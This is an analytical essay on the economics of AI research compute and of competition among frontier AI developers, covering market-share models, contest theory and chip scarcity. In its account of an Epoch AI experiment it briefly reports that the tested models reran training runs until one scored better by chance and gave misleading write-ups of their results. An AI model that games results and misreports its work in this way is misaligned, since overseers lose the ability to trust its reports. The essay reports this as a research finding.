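Greater efficiency can raise or lower the return to research compute. Doubling efficiency raises the value of more chips when AI can do 90% of the tasks, but lowers it slightly when AI can do only half. With half the tasks, AI already does its share quickly, so progress depends on the human share, and no number of chips can raise output above 5.9. A better model can therefore reduce the return to research compute if it only gets faster at tasks that AI could already do.

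Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration with a fixed number of chips and people. Efficiency gains alone could not sustain it because tasks that only humans can do would limit research, and capability gains alone could not because they would spread the same AI labor over more tasks. Efficiency and capability must both improve fast enough relative to research effort, which Tadepalli expresses as a return above 1.

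The baseline return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. It is the annual growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research labor (0.86), both in logarithms. The baseline return for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. When Tadepalli varied the inputs over plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the data are weak. For example, the four sources for efficiency growth give rates from 0.09 to 1.17 a year.

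"Compute" in this model means only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, not the chips that run experiments or train the next AI system. The table therefore shows why a developer with a more capable AI would want to run more copies of it as researchers, but not whether the developer would want more chips for experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, the larger workforce would soon be waiting for experimental results, and the chips that run experiments would be the most valuable.

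### Experiments with AI researchers

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, on topics such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. A model proposed one experiment at a time, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt on each problem was the baseline.

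The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as that baseline, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as a chip that runs 2.3 times as fast. In the research equation with ε = 1/2, it raises both research speed and the gain from any given addition of compute by about 52%.

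The study also comes close to measuring the cross-effect directly. In the last ten of the 40 hours, Claude Fable 5.1 improved its solution in 43% of runs, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5. Even older models, such as o1, often did little more than adjust the settings of their first working solution. The better model thus benefited more often from the same extra compute, although these figures do not measure how large the improvements were.

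Some evidence also points to substitution. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between experiments instead of waiting for results. This raised its efficiency with experimental compute by an estimated 38%, though the interval around that estimate includes zero, and it increased total cost by 53%. If the effect is real, a developer can run somewhat fewer experiments by spending more inference compute on planning them.

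The benchmark covers a part of research that is favorable to AI models. The problems are already defined, each experiment fits on one chip, and a quick and reliable score shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model solutions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did the human experts' solutions, so these problems may not require invention.

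*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested invention directly. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of chip time, 75 times as much as in TasteVal, to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method developed by humans, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper that introduced that method.

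GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its technique slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups of the results were misleading. Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training but still did not fully match it, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

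The models in this experiment used a great deal of compute and achieved little. More chips would probably not have helped much without a better model, as one would expect if capability and research compute are complements. The misleading write-ups also create work, because people have to check the results before a developer can rely on them. The experiment covers only one problem and one human method, so it cannot give a general success rate. Both models had the same amount of compute, so it also does not measure how the return to compute changes with capability.

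### From faster research to larger research budgets

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

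Compute for R&D matters as well as compute for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more R&D compute for them. Tadepalli assumes that software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI assistance doubles effective labor, progress speeds up by 46%, and the gain from doubling compute rises from 37% to 54% of the original rate of progress. If the company then doubles its compute, it progresses twice as fast as it did at the start.

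After accounting for such an increase in compute, Tadepalli attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. The split depends partly on how credit is defined, because AI and compute are complements and some of the gain comes only from having both. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of compute's share. But a company with fast-growing revenue might have bought many of them anyway.

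Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This could mean that AI labor substitutes easily for experiments, or equally that Anthropic has bought enough compute to keep its researchers supplied.

Research budgets are large enough for these effects to matter. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, excluding final training runs. An AI that chose experiments better would reduce some of that spending or get more out of it, although part of the money pays for generating data.

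Companies at the frontier probably need more experiments than those behind them, because nobody has yet shown which of the many plausible research directions work at scale. Followers can learn which ones work from publications, rumors, or the behavior of the leader's models, and can skip many of the failed experiments.

If followers need to run fewer experiments than the company at the frontier, they should devote a larger share of R&D spending to final training runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% when the training of its video models is excluded. Three companies are too few to confirm the pattern. If it holds, a model that designs experiments well is worth the most to the company at the frontier, which has the most experiments to run.

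## Why would competition push developers to train at the frontier?

Most models have close substitutes, so a developer's revenue depends on how its model compares with the others. When a rival releases a better model, a developer can lose customers even though its own model works as well as before. The faster customers switch, the stronger the reason to keep training near the frontier, even if each improvement costs more than the last.

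### A short lag can cost most of the revenue

Economists often describe choices among rival products with a logit model. Buyers compare capability and price, but they also differ in their needs, so a slightly better model attracts more buyers without attracting all of them. If prices are equal, model i has the market share

s_i = e^(θk_i) / Σ_j e^(θk_j)

where k_i is its capability, the sum covers everything buyers can choose, and θ measures how strongly they respond to capability. (This θ has nothing to do with the demand exponent in earlier sections.)

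A model's market share is s = x/(x + D), where x = e^(θk) and D is the sum of the corresponding terms for its rivals. If the model improves while its rivals do not, its share increases with k at the rate θxD/(x + D)², which equals θs(1 − s). This rate is highest when the model has half the market.

If buyers spend M in total, the improvement adds revenue at the rate Mθs(1 − s), so a larger market makes better models more valuable. The developer also needs enough chips to serve the customers it wins. Anthropic tightened usage limits and had frequent outages in early 2026 while its models were among the most popular, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026).

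*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates θ at 2.74 from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy access to models from many developers. The paper's capability index combines benchmark scores, and one unit is a standard deviation across paid models. The frontier rose by about 1.03 units a year.

The table applies these numbers to two developers that share a market. The last column shows how far the lagging developer would have to cut its price to win back half the market. In the model, a 1% price cut raises a developer's sales relative to its rival's by about β%, and estimates of β range from 0.69 to about 2.

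| Lag behind the rival | Share at equal prices | Price needed for half the market, relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 3 months | 33% | 36–70% |
| 6 months | 20% | 13–49% |
| 12 months | 6% | 2–24% |

According to Second Thoughts, a lag of about eight months makes an AI product uncompetitive. This fits the table, where an eight-month lag leaves a share of 13%. The table shows shares after buyers have had time to switch. On OpenRouter, half of that adjustment takes about five and a half weeks.

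The price column is the least certain. *State of AI* (2026) finds that across models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This understates how sensitive buyers are to price, because better models tend to cost more. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that host the same open model and finds that a 1% lower price goes with about 1.1% more use. It also finds that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept more than half of OpenRouter's traffic throughout 2025. Buyers evidently want some things from a model that benchmarks do not capture and low prices do not make up for.

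### One large lead or several small ones

The logit formula also implies that a developer with a small market share can gain more from one large lead than from several small ones. Suppose a developer has 10% of the market and rivals match any lead within three months. If it gets 0.25 units ahead in each of four quarters, its share rises to 18% each time, a gain of 8 points per quarter, or 32 in total. If it instead gets a full unit ahead for one quarter, its share rises to 63%, a gain of 53 points. This happens because the share gained from a small improvement is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the developer's current share, and s(1 − s) increases with s until s reaches one half.

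By contrast, a developer that already has half the market gains more from four small leads (66 points in total) than from a single large one (44 points), because there are few customers left to win.

These figures leave out the cost of training, which rises steeply with the size of the lead. They also leave out the cost of each release, such as testing the model and preparing to serve it. Zhang and colleagues show that a fixed cost per release gives a developer a reason to save up improvements. Let G(Δ) be the extra annual profit from releasing a model Δ better than the current one, F the cost of a release, g the yearly growth of the developer's capability, and r the interest rate. The developer should release when

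gG′(Δ)/r = G(Δ) − rF

The left side is the value of the larger profits a developer can earn by waiting a little longer. The right side is the profit it gives up meanwhile, less the interest it saves by paying F later. A developer with a small share waits while gains are accelerating, then releases once they start to level off. A higher F makes the wait longer and the jump larger.

### How quickly models lose market share

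Zhang and colleagues reconstructed weekly sales on OpenRouter from archived web pages. Their data cover 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one set of trained weights on sale under its own name, so its capability never changes. They call a version "frontier" if it ranked in the top tenth of available versions when it came out. They could follow 62 frontier versions for at least half a year.

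The median frontier version lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks and three quarters within twenty, counting from four weeks after its launch. A year later it had about 4% left. Developers rarely changed their prices in that time.

To find out who took the lost share, Zhang and colleagues studied the 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year. Newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of it, and newer versions from the same developer took 10–14%. This accounting needs a reference group of models whose appeal stays constant, and Zhang and colleagues chose versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices. Cutoffs between 12 and 45 weeks put the rivals' part at 76–90%, but a cutoff of 52 weeks lowers it to 53%. If buyers switch more readily between one developer's own models than the basic logit model allows, the developer's own newer versions take about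 a third of the decline, while rivals still take 79%. (These add up to more than 100% because the older version's own appeal rises in that calculation.)

Demirer and colleagues found a different pattern after some launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, and other popular models lost hardly any. According to Zhang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had held more than 80% of OpenRouter's paid revenue and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks. Customers seem to move to the successor first, with rivals gaining some of them over the following months. Demirer and colleagues looked only at the weeks around each launch, so the two findings are compatible.

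A version's decline therefore overstates what its developer loses. A developer that released nothing new would fare worse, because its capability would stay fixed while its rivals' rose by g_A a year. Its share would shrink at the proportional rate θ(1 − s)g_A. A developer with 27% of the market would start losing share at a rate of 2.07 log points a year, and the rate would rise as its share fell. After one year, it would have about 2% of the market.

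Nobody has observed a leading developer stopping in this way, but the formula does well where Zhang and colleagues could test it. They applied it to frontier versions in twelve kinds of use, such as programming and law, and the measured declines were on average 0.96 times the predicted ones. The formula clearly failed for translation, where it predicts a steady decline but the data show none.

### A growing market cushions the loss and raises the stakes

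OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier version's first year. The median version still on sale at the end of that year therefore earned only 8% less than it had shortly after launch, even though it had lost about nine tenths of its share of that revenue.

However, OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers. If it had grown only as fast as the total revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the same fall in share would have cut a version's revenue by 67–78%. A developer that looks only at its revenue may also miss how much it is losing, because it would have earned twelve times as much if it had kept its share on OpenRouter.

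Developers keep some of the benefit of training a frontier model after its sales have faded. They can reuse the data, methods and infrastructure, and they can often build later versions on the same base model. Zhang and colleagues estimated how long this advantage lasts by studying 47 occasions when a developer's own release clearly improved its position relative to the five leading developers. The average lead fell from 0.51 units to 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Depending on how they define a clear improvement, leads shrink by roughly 40–50% a year, compared with 96% for a version's revenue share. The estimate is imprecise, with a 90% interval of about 16% to 76% a year.

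The slower loss matters because a single version may not pay for the research behind it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60% profit margin, a version must reach annual revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch to break even. For ten closed models with rough cost estimates, they estimate a median lifetime profit of 2.6 times the cost of the final training run, with a range of 0.1 to 28. But OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than ten times as much on research compute in 2025 as on the final runs of the models they released that year. On these figures, a typical version would pay for its final run but not for its share of the research, so the rest of the return has to come from later models.

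### Many buyers do not need the best model

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing one line of code. The data omit large companies with negotiated contracts and the developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect contract customers to switch more slowly, because they have to check that a new model works with their systems. In consumer products, the developer usually moves everyone to its new model at once, so the old version loses its share without rivals gaining revenue.

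Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of the business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service in their data used only one model in any given month. Most of the others did more than 90% of their work with one model. These customers may be loyal, but they could also move all their work to a better model when one appears. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that demand for three new models on OpenRouter settled within a few weeks of release.

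The pressure also varies by use. A frontier version's share halves in nine weeks in programming, which accounts for half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, but takes about seven months to halve in role-play. Estimates of θ range from 3.0 in programming to 0.5 in trivia, so a trivia application has little reason to pay for a better model.

Most traffic goes to models below the frontier. In December 2025, 90% of OpenRouter's traffic went to models that scored about 0.6 or less on an intelligence index where the best model scored above 0.7. Traffic understates the frontier's share of revenue because the best models cost more. Even so, a developer can find many customers without training at the frontier, especially if it can serve them cheaply. Competition for programmers gives developers a much stronger reason to train at the frontier.

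### Jumping ahead or falling back

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues apply the logit estimates to a race among three equal developers. Each has 27% of the market, and the remaining 19% goes mainly to free or small models. A developer that gets 0.3 units ahead, or about three and a half months of progress, gains 19 points and raises its share to 46%. If it falls 0.3 units behind, it loses only 13 points and its share drops to 14%.

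Profit is therefore convex in capability around a tie, and a developer whose rivals keep pace with the frontier does better by jumping ahead or falling back than by keeping pace. If this holds for all three developers, there is no equilibrium in which each invests the same steady amount. In a numerical version of the problem, a developer 0.3 units behind invests almost nothing, while one 0.3 units ahead keeps up with the frontier.

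Zhang and colleagues also solve a simpler game with two developers. Each month, each developer either releases a model at the current frontier, for a fixed cost, or lets its existing model age. When a release costs 0.4–0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six models a year, one or two months after its rival, and the lead changes hands 8 to 12 times a year. When it costs 4–6%, they release little more than once a year. For costs between 1% and 3%, Zhang and colleagues find no equilibrium in which both developers follow a fixed rule, because each developer's best response keeps changing the other's.

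The real market partly resembles the game. Anthropic's median frontier release came one week after a rival's, sooner than in the game, though Anthropic also had more than one rival. But Anthropic had the most revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, a much steadier lead than one might expect from the game's alternating capability leads.

Developers in the game also cannot affect how fast the research frontier advances. They choose only how often to release a model that reaches it, so the results cover the pace of releases but not how large competition would make training runs.

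### Does the race produce too little investment?

Part of what each developer wins in a race comes from its rivals, so people often assume that racing developers spend too much. Zhang and colleagues compare these gains at rivals' expense with the benefit to customers that a developer cannot charge for.

Suppose a developer with share s makes a small improvement, and write s₀ for the share of buyers who choose none of the leading developers. Per dollar of market revenue and unit of improvement, the developer takes sales of θs(1 − s₀ − s) from its main rivals. If m is their profit margin, they lose m times that amount in profit. The developer's own customers benefit as much as they would from a price cut, which is worth θs/β to them. Dividing the rivals' loss by the customers' benefit gives

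βm(1 − s₀ − s)

A developer that sets its price to maximize profit has a margin of 1/(β(1 − s)). If every developer has that margin, the ratio of rivals' loss to customers' benefit becomes (1 − s₀ − s)/(1 − s), or 0.54/0.73 = 0.74. Customers gain more than rivals lose, so developers invest too little. A planner who counted everyone's gains and losses would value a small improvement 17% more than the developer does.

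The sensitivity to capability, θ, cancels out, so faster loss of market share does not by itself show that the race is wasteful. The ratio stays below 1 because some customers that a better model attracts do not come from leading rivals, so those rivals lose no profit on them.

The main estimate of β, 0.69, is inconsistent with the assumption that developers maximize profit, because a seller facing buyers this insensitive to price would gain by raising its price. But across all of Zhang and colleagues' estimates of β, and margins between 40% and 80%, the ratio ranges from 0.15 to 0.89, which still implies too little investment. In the two-developer game, a planner would also release models more often than the competitors do, and a cartel less often.

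The comparison covers only profits, customers' benefits and the cost of compute, and it holds rivals' investment plans fixed. Including harm from faster progress could reverse the answer, while including the benefit that rivals get from copying an improvement would strengthen it.

### Longer tasks make reliability more valuable

A better model may also be able to take on work that weaker models cannot finish. *The Power Game* (2026), an unsigned theoretical draft without data, derives how much this could be worth. Suppose a task has n steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. If λ is the error rate per step, the task succeeds with probability e^(−λn). A finished task pays n^a, where a is a positive constant unrelated to the training exponent in earlier sections. The expected payoff is then

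n^a · e^(−λn)

The payoff from a task of length n is n^a · e^(−λn), where λ is the error rate. Its logarithm, a·ln n − λn, has slope a/n − λ, which is zero at the best task length, n = a/λ. At that length, the payoff is (a/λ)^a · e^(−a). Halving the error rate therefore doubles the best length and multiplies the payoff by 2^a.

With a = 2 and an error rate of 1%, the task with the highest expected payoff has 200 steps. At 0.5% it has 400 steps, and the expected payoff is four times as high. The success rate is about 14% in both cases, because the user uses the entire improvement to attempt longer tasks. A customer who always needs the same ten steps gains much less from the better model. Their success rate rises only from 90% to 95%, and halving the error rate again adds only about 2 points.

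Whether the payoff is convex in capability depends on how capability is measured. Suppose the payoff is proportional to λ^(−a), where λ is the error rate. If each halving of the error rate counts as an equal step in capability, the payoff is convex for any positive a. If capability is 1/λ, the payoff is convex only when a is above 1. The return on a training budget depends on how the error rate responds to compute. If the error rate falls in proportion to C^(−c), where C is training compute, the payoff grows as C^(ac), and training has increasing returns only if ac is above 1. With a = 2 and c = 0.3, for example, ac is 0.6 and returns diminish.

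The exponential formula has some experimental support. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fit METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curves cannot establish whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce an apparent decline even if every task has a constant failure rate.

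The factor of 2^a holds whenever halving the error rate doubles the length of the tasks that a model can finish at any given success rate, even if the failure rate isn't constant. But four experiments by Zhao with two open models suggest that longer tasks bring an extra penalty. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, the models did worse even on the early steps shared by the short and long tasks, apparently in large part because the longer tasks had longer lists to read. If such a penalty made failures accumulate as n^1.25 instead of n, halving the error rate with a = 2 would triple the payoff instead of quadrupling it.

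The exponent a determines how much a lead is worth to a developer. With a = 2, a model with twice its rival's error rate offers a quarter of the rival's value on tasks of the best length. *The Power Game* assumes that in part of this market buyers see no other difference between models, so the leader earns the difference in value and the laggard earns nothing. It also assumes that the cost of gaining a small lead from a tie is proportional to the square of the lead, while the gain is proportional to the lead itself. A small enough lead is then always profitable, so two tied developers cannot both stop training. A fixed cost for each training run could change this conclusion by making small leads unprofitable.

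### Scarce chips turn the race into income for chip owners

If the supply of chips is fixed, developers cannot all train more without taking chips away from customers. *The Power Game* assumes that there are Q chips, that developers use T of them for training, and that customers spend a fixed amount W to use the rest. The price per chip is then

W/(Q − T)

and developers pay WT/(Q − T) for training. With W = 100 and Q = 100:

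| Chips used for training | Chips left for serving | Price per chip | Cost of training | Total income of chip owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 | 400 | 500 |

Going from 50 to 80 training chips raises the amount of training by 60% but quadruples its cost. Customers still spend 100 but get 20 chips instead of 50, so the price per chip rises from 2 to 5. All the extra money goes to whoever owns the chips. A developer that uses its own chips gives up the same amount, because it could have rented them out.

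Each developer also raises its rivals' costs when it buys more chips. Suppose two developers use 25 training chips each, at a price of 2. One more chip costs the buyer 2 and raises the price by about 0.04, which adds about 1 to the cost of each developer's existing 25 chips. The buyer therefore pays about 3 more, and its rival pays about 1 more for the same chips. These higher payments transfer money to chip owners but do not use up resources. Society loses the work that customers can no longer do with the chips diverted to training.

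Second Thoughts reports that rents for four-year-old Nvidia H100 chips began to rise sharply in 2026 after years of decline, so chips were scarce. The essay attributes the increase to the growing use of AI agents, which raises demand for chips to run models, not train them, so the increase does not show that a training race caused the scarcity.

Fixed customer spending is a strong assumption because it removes the complementarity between capability and serving compute. If better models led customers to spend 150 instead of 100, a chip would cost 3 instead of 2 when developers use 50 chips for training, so successful training would make later training more expensive. A larger chip supply would make training less expensive. With 150 chips and customer spending still at 100, developers could use 80 chips for training at a cost of about 114 instead of 400.

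## Does a rival's spending make a developer spend more or less?

Whether a developer responds to a rival's spending by spending more or less depends largely on who is ahead. The rival's spending may make the race closer, which makes another chip more valuable to the developer, or it may put the rival so far ahead that another chip hardly matters. Complementarity between the developer's own inputs does not determine its response.

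### A contest for one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth V, such as the extra profit from having the best model for a year. They buy x₁ and x₂ training chips at a cost of r each, and the first developer wins with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Its expected profit is

V·x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − r·x₁

One more chip adds V·x₂/(x₁ + x₂)² to its expected winnings. The developer should buy chips until this equals r, so its best response is

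x₁ = √(V·x₂/r) − x₂

The best response rises until x₂ = V/(4r) and then falls. The table shows it for V = 100 and r = 1.

| Rival's chips | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A developer that is ahead responds to a rival's extra spending by spending more, and one that is behind responds by spending less. The switch happens when both have 25 chips. If the rival has very few chips, the developer will almost certainly win anyway, so another chip gains it little. Each chip matters more as the rival catches up and the result becomes less certain. Once the rival is ahead, its extra spending makes the result more certain again, so another chip gains the developer less.

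Each developer's best response to a rival spending 25 is to spend 25 as well, so parity is also the equilibrium. A small change in one developer's spending there has almost no effect on the other's best response. Competition still makes them spend a total of 50 on a prize of 100.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a similar contest, in which the odds of winning depend on performance, and performance is proportional to compute raised to a power β. If we leave out the model's safety spending, two equal developers buy βV/(4r) chips each. With β = 0.3, that is 7.5 chips, compared with 25 when β = 1. Diminishing returns greatly reduce spending, but the turning point stays at parity.

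With more than two developers, a developer responds to higher spending by its rivals by spending more if it has more chips than all of them combined, and by spending less if it has fewer. Three equal developers are all below that threshold, so each would spend less if its rivals spent more. Each buys 22 chips, fewer than in a race between two, but the total rises from 50 to 67.

The logit model of market share has the same property, because a developer's gain from a small improvement is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is its market share. If a rival's new model reduces that share from 27% to 20%, the gain falls by about 19%. A developer with more than half the market would instead gain more from improving after losing a little share.

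### When the prize depends on serving chips

To add complementarity between training and serving chips, suppose that each developer's prize is proportional to its serving fleet. In equilibrium, with prizes V₁ and V₂, the first developer's training compute is

x₁ = V₁²·V₂ / (r(V₁ + V₂)²)

and the second's follows by swapping V₁ and V₂. With r = 1:

| Prizes | Training compute | Total |
|---|---|---|
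| 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.625 and 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 8 and 1 | 0.79 and 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.89 and 0.44 | 1.33 |

The prizes add up to 5 in both of the first two rows, but total spending is 36% lower when the prizes are unequal. The weaker developer has less to win and a smaller chance of winning it, so it spends about three quarters less than it does with equal prizes. The stronger developer's prize is 60% larger, but it spends only 2% more because its rival is easy to beat.

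In the last two rows, one developer doubles its serving fleet. That developer trains more in both cases. Its rival trains less if the stronger developer expanded and more if the weaker one did, even though the complementarity within each developer is the same in both cases.

Inequality does not reduce effort in every contest. In Reichert's model of status contests, where the prizes are determined in equilibrium, a small difference in ability can raise total effort.

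So far the serving fleets have been fixed. If a developer also chooses its serving fleet, and must order the chips before it knows who will win, complementarity makes a rival's spending more likely to discourage its own. A rival's extra training always lowers the developer's chance of winning, so the developer orders fewer serving chips, which makes its own training less valuable too.

For example, suppose that each serving chip earns 1 if the developer wins, S serving chips cost S²/432, and training chips cost 1 each. When its rival buys more training chips, the developer now buys more too only if it has more than twice as many as the rival. If the rival goes from 16 training chips to 27, the developer's best response falls from 32 to 27. If the rival buys more than 27, the developer's best response is to leave the race.

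### The sign of the cross-effect

Two budgets are strategic complements if a rival's spending raises the developer's marginal payoff, which is what the developer gains from one more unit of its own spending, and strategic substitutes if it lowers it. Bulow and colleagues stress that the test is marginal payoff, not total profit. In the first table, when a rival goes from 4 chips to 16, the developer loses almost half its profit, but its best response rises from 16 chips to 24.

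Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, set separate conditions for the two kinds of complementarity. Increasing one of a player's inputs must not lower the return to its other inputs, and increasing any rival's input must not lower the return to any of the player's inputs. The contest with serving chips always meets the first condition but fails the second, because a rival's training lowers the value of the developer's serving chips whoever is ahead.

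If a game meets both conditions, along with some technical ones, anything that raises one developer's return to spending, such as cheaper chips, can lead them all to spend more. There may also be several equilibria, some with low spending and some with high. If each developer is worse off when its rivals spend more, they all prefer the equilibrium with the lowest spending, and no developer would gain by deviating from it while the others stayed.

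In Milgrom and Roberts's example of an arms race, each country's payoff is B(x₁ − x₂) − C(x₁), where x₁ is its own stock of arms, x₂ is its enemy's, and C is the cost. They assume that B is concave, so falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. A country then always gains more from extra arms when its enemy has more. An AI race has this property only if B has the same shape. In Zhang and colleagues' market estimates, a developer that shares the market with two equal rivals gains more by getting ahead than it loses by falling behind, so it gains less from extra spending when a rival spends more.

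In an arms race that lasts several periods, Milgrom and Roberts's conditions hold for the stock of arms but not for yearly investment, because a country that built more last year may need to build less this year. Annual AI budgets can also be misleading, because a developer may respond to a rival by buying chips earlier without ending up with more of them.

The test on marginal payoffs is also sufficient but not necessary. Milgrom and Roberts note that a well-known model of patent races fails the test on its original payoffs but passes it on their logarithms. Taking logarithms changes the marginal payoffs but not which choice is best.

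Logarithms also help to explain a result by Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. AI companies in this model compete for a prize Π and share a risk of catastrophe, which would also destroy the value B that each company keeps if it loses the race. If one company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win. With three or more equal companies, this has two opposing effects on a rival:

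- Speed improves its odds by more, because they are closer to even.
- It has more to lose in a catastrophe, so the same gain is smaller relative to what it puts at risk.

If companies are moving at nearly equal speeds and one slows down, its rivals also slow down when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies, and speed up when it is smaller. This threshold is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. Gan's main example has three companies and a Π/B of exactly 3, so a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others.

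Financial trading is a clear case of strategic substitutes, although the competitors there use AI instead of developing it. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026), traders use compute to analyze public information. As rivals adopt stronger AI, market prices reflect more of that analysis. A trader can then learn it from the price, so upgrading its own AI brings less benefit. In one example, the benefit falls by more than half.

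### Favorites and underdogs

Developers often announce large projects before their rivals have set their budgets. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) found that if the favorite, the contestant more likely to win, can commit to a level of effort in advance, it chooses more effort than it would if both moved at once, while an underdog that can commit in advance chooses less.

The contest with prizes of 4 and 1 shows why. If both developers choose at the same time, they spend 0.64 and 0.16.

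| Who commits first | Favorite's spending | Underdog's spending | Favorite's profit | Underdog's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.64 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.04 |
| Favorite | 1.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Underdog | 0.44 | 0.06 | 3.06 | 0.06 |

The favorite spends enough to make the underdog give up. The underdog does better by first showing that it is not much of a threat, which leads the favorite to spend less. Both then earn more than if they had chosen their spending at the same time.

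*Commitment in Symmetric Contests* (Possajennikov, 2008) proves that, in a broad class of contests, committing first gives neither of two equal developers an advantage. The rival's response reaches its turning point at parity and is flat there, so a developer cannot gain by trying to influence it. With more than two equal contestants, committing first does bring an advantage. Dixit finds that any one of them will overcommit if none has a better than even chance of winning, because the others respond by cutting back.

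People behave partly as this theory predicts. In an experiment in *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992), favorites who moved first overcommitted, and underdogs often chose the best response. Together, the players also spent a significantly larger share of the prize's value than when neither could commit.

Commitment works only if rivals believe the developer cannot back out. A data center the developer has already built is more convincing than a rental contract like Anthropic's with SpaceX, which either side will soon be able to end.

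### Competition on price

In the contests above, rivals affect a developer's chance of winning but not the size of its prize. If developers also compete on price, there is less profit to win. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, examine this in an extension of their model of AI and renewable energy. A developer chooses a capability x between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that current methods can achieve. What customers will pay is θx^λ, and the developer needs x^(1+α) units of compute, each of which uses a fixed amount of energy. (These letters have different meanings from those in earlier sections.)

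Gui and Dai first consider a monopolist. If λ is at least 1 + α, the value of capability keeps up with its cost, and the monopolist raises capability to the frontier once it has enough cheap renewable power. They then extend the model to two developers, who choose their capabilities and then their prices. Competition can lower the return to capability. The developers share the market, so each earns less from a model of a given quality, and price competition can make revenue grow more slowly as capability rises.

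The paper's formulas for equilibrium prices let us calculate how much each developer loses. The table measures capability as x^λ, which is proportional to what customers will pay, and sets the leader's capability at 100. Revenue is scaled so that a monopolist with the leader's model would earn 100.

| Follower's capability | Leader's revenue | Follower's revenue | Leader's gain from one more unit | Follower's gain from one more unit |
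|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follower | 100 | – | 1.00 | – |
| 25 | 85 | 5 | 1.02 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 65 | 8 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| 75 | 38 | 7 | 1.34 | −0.15 |

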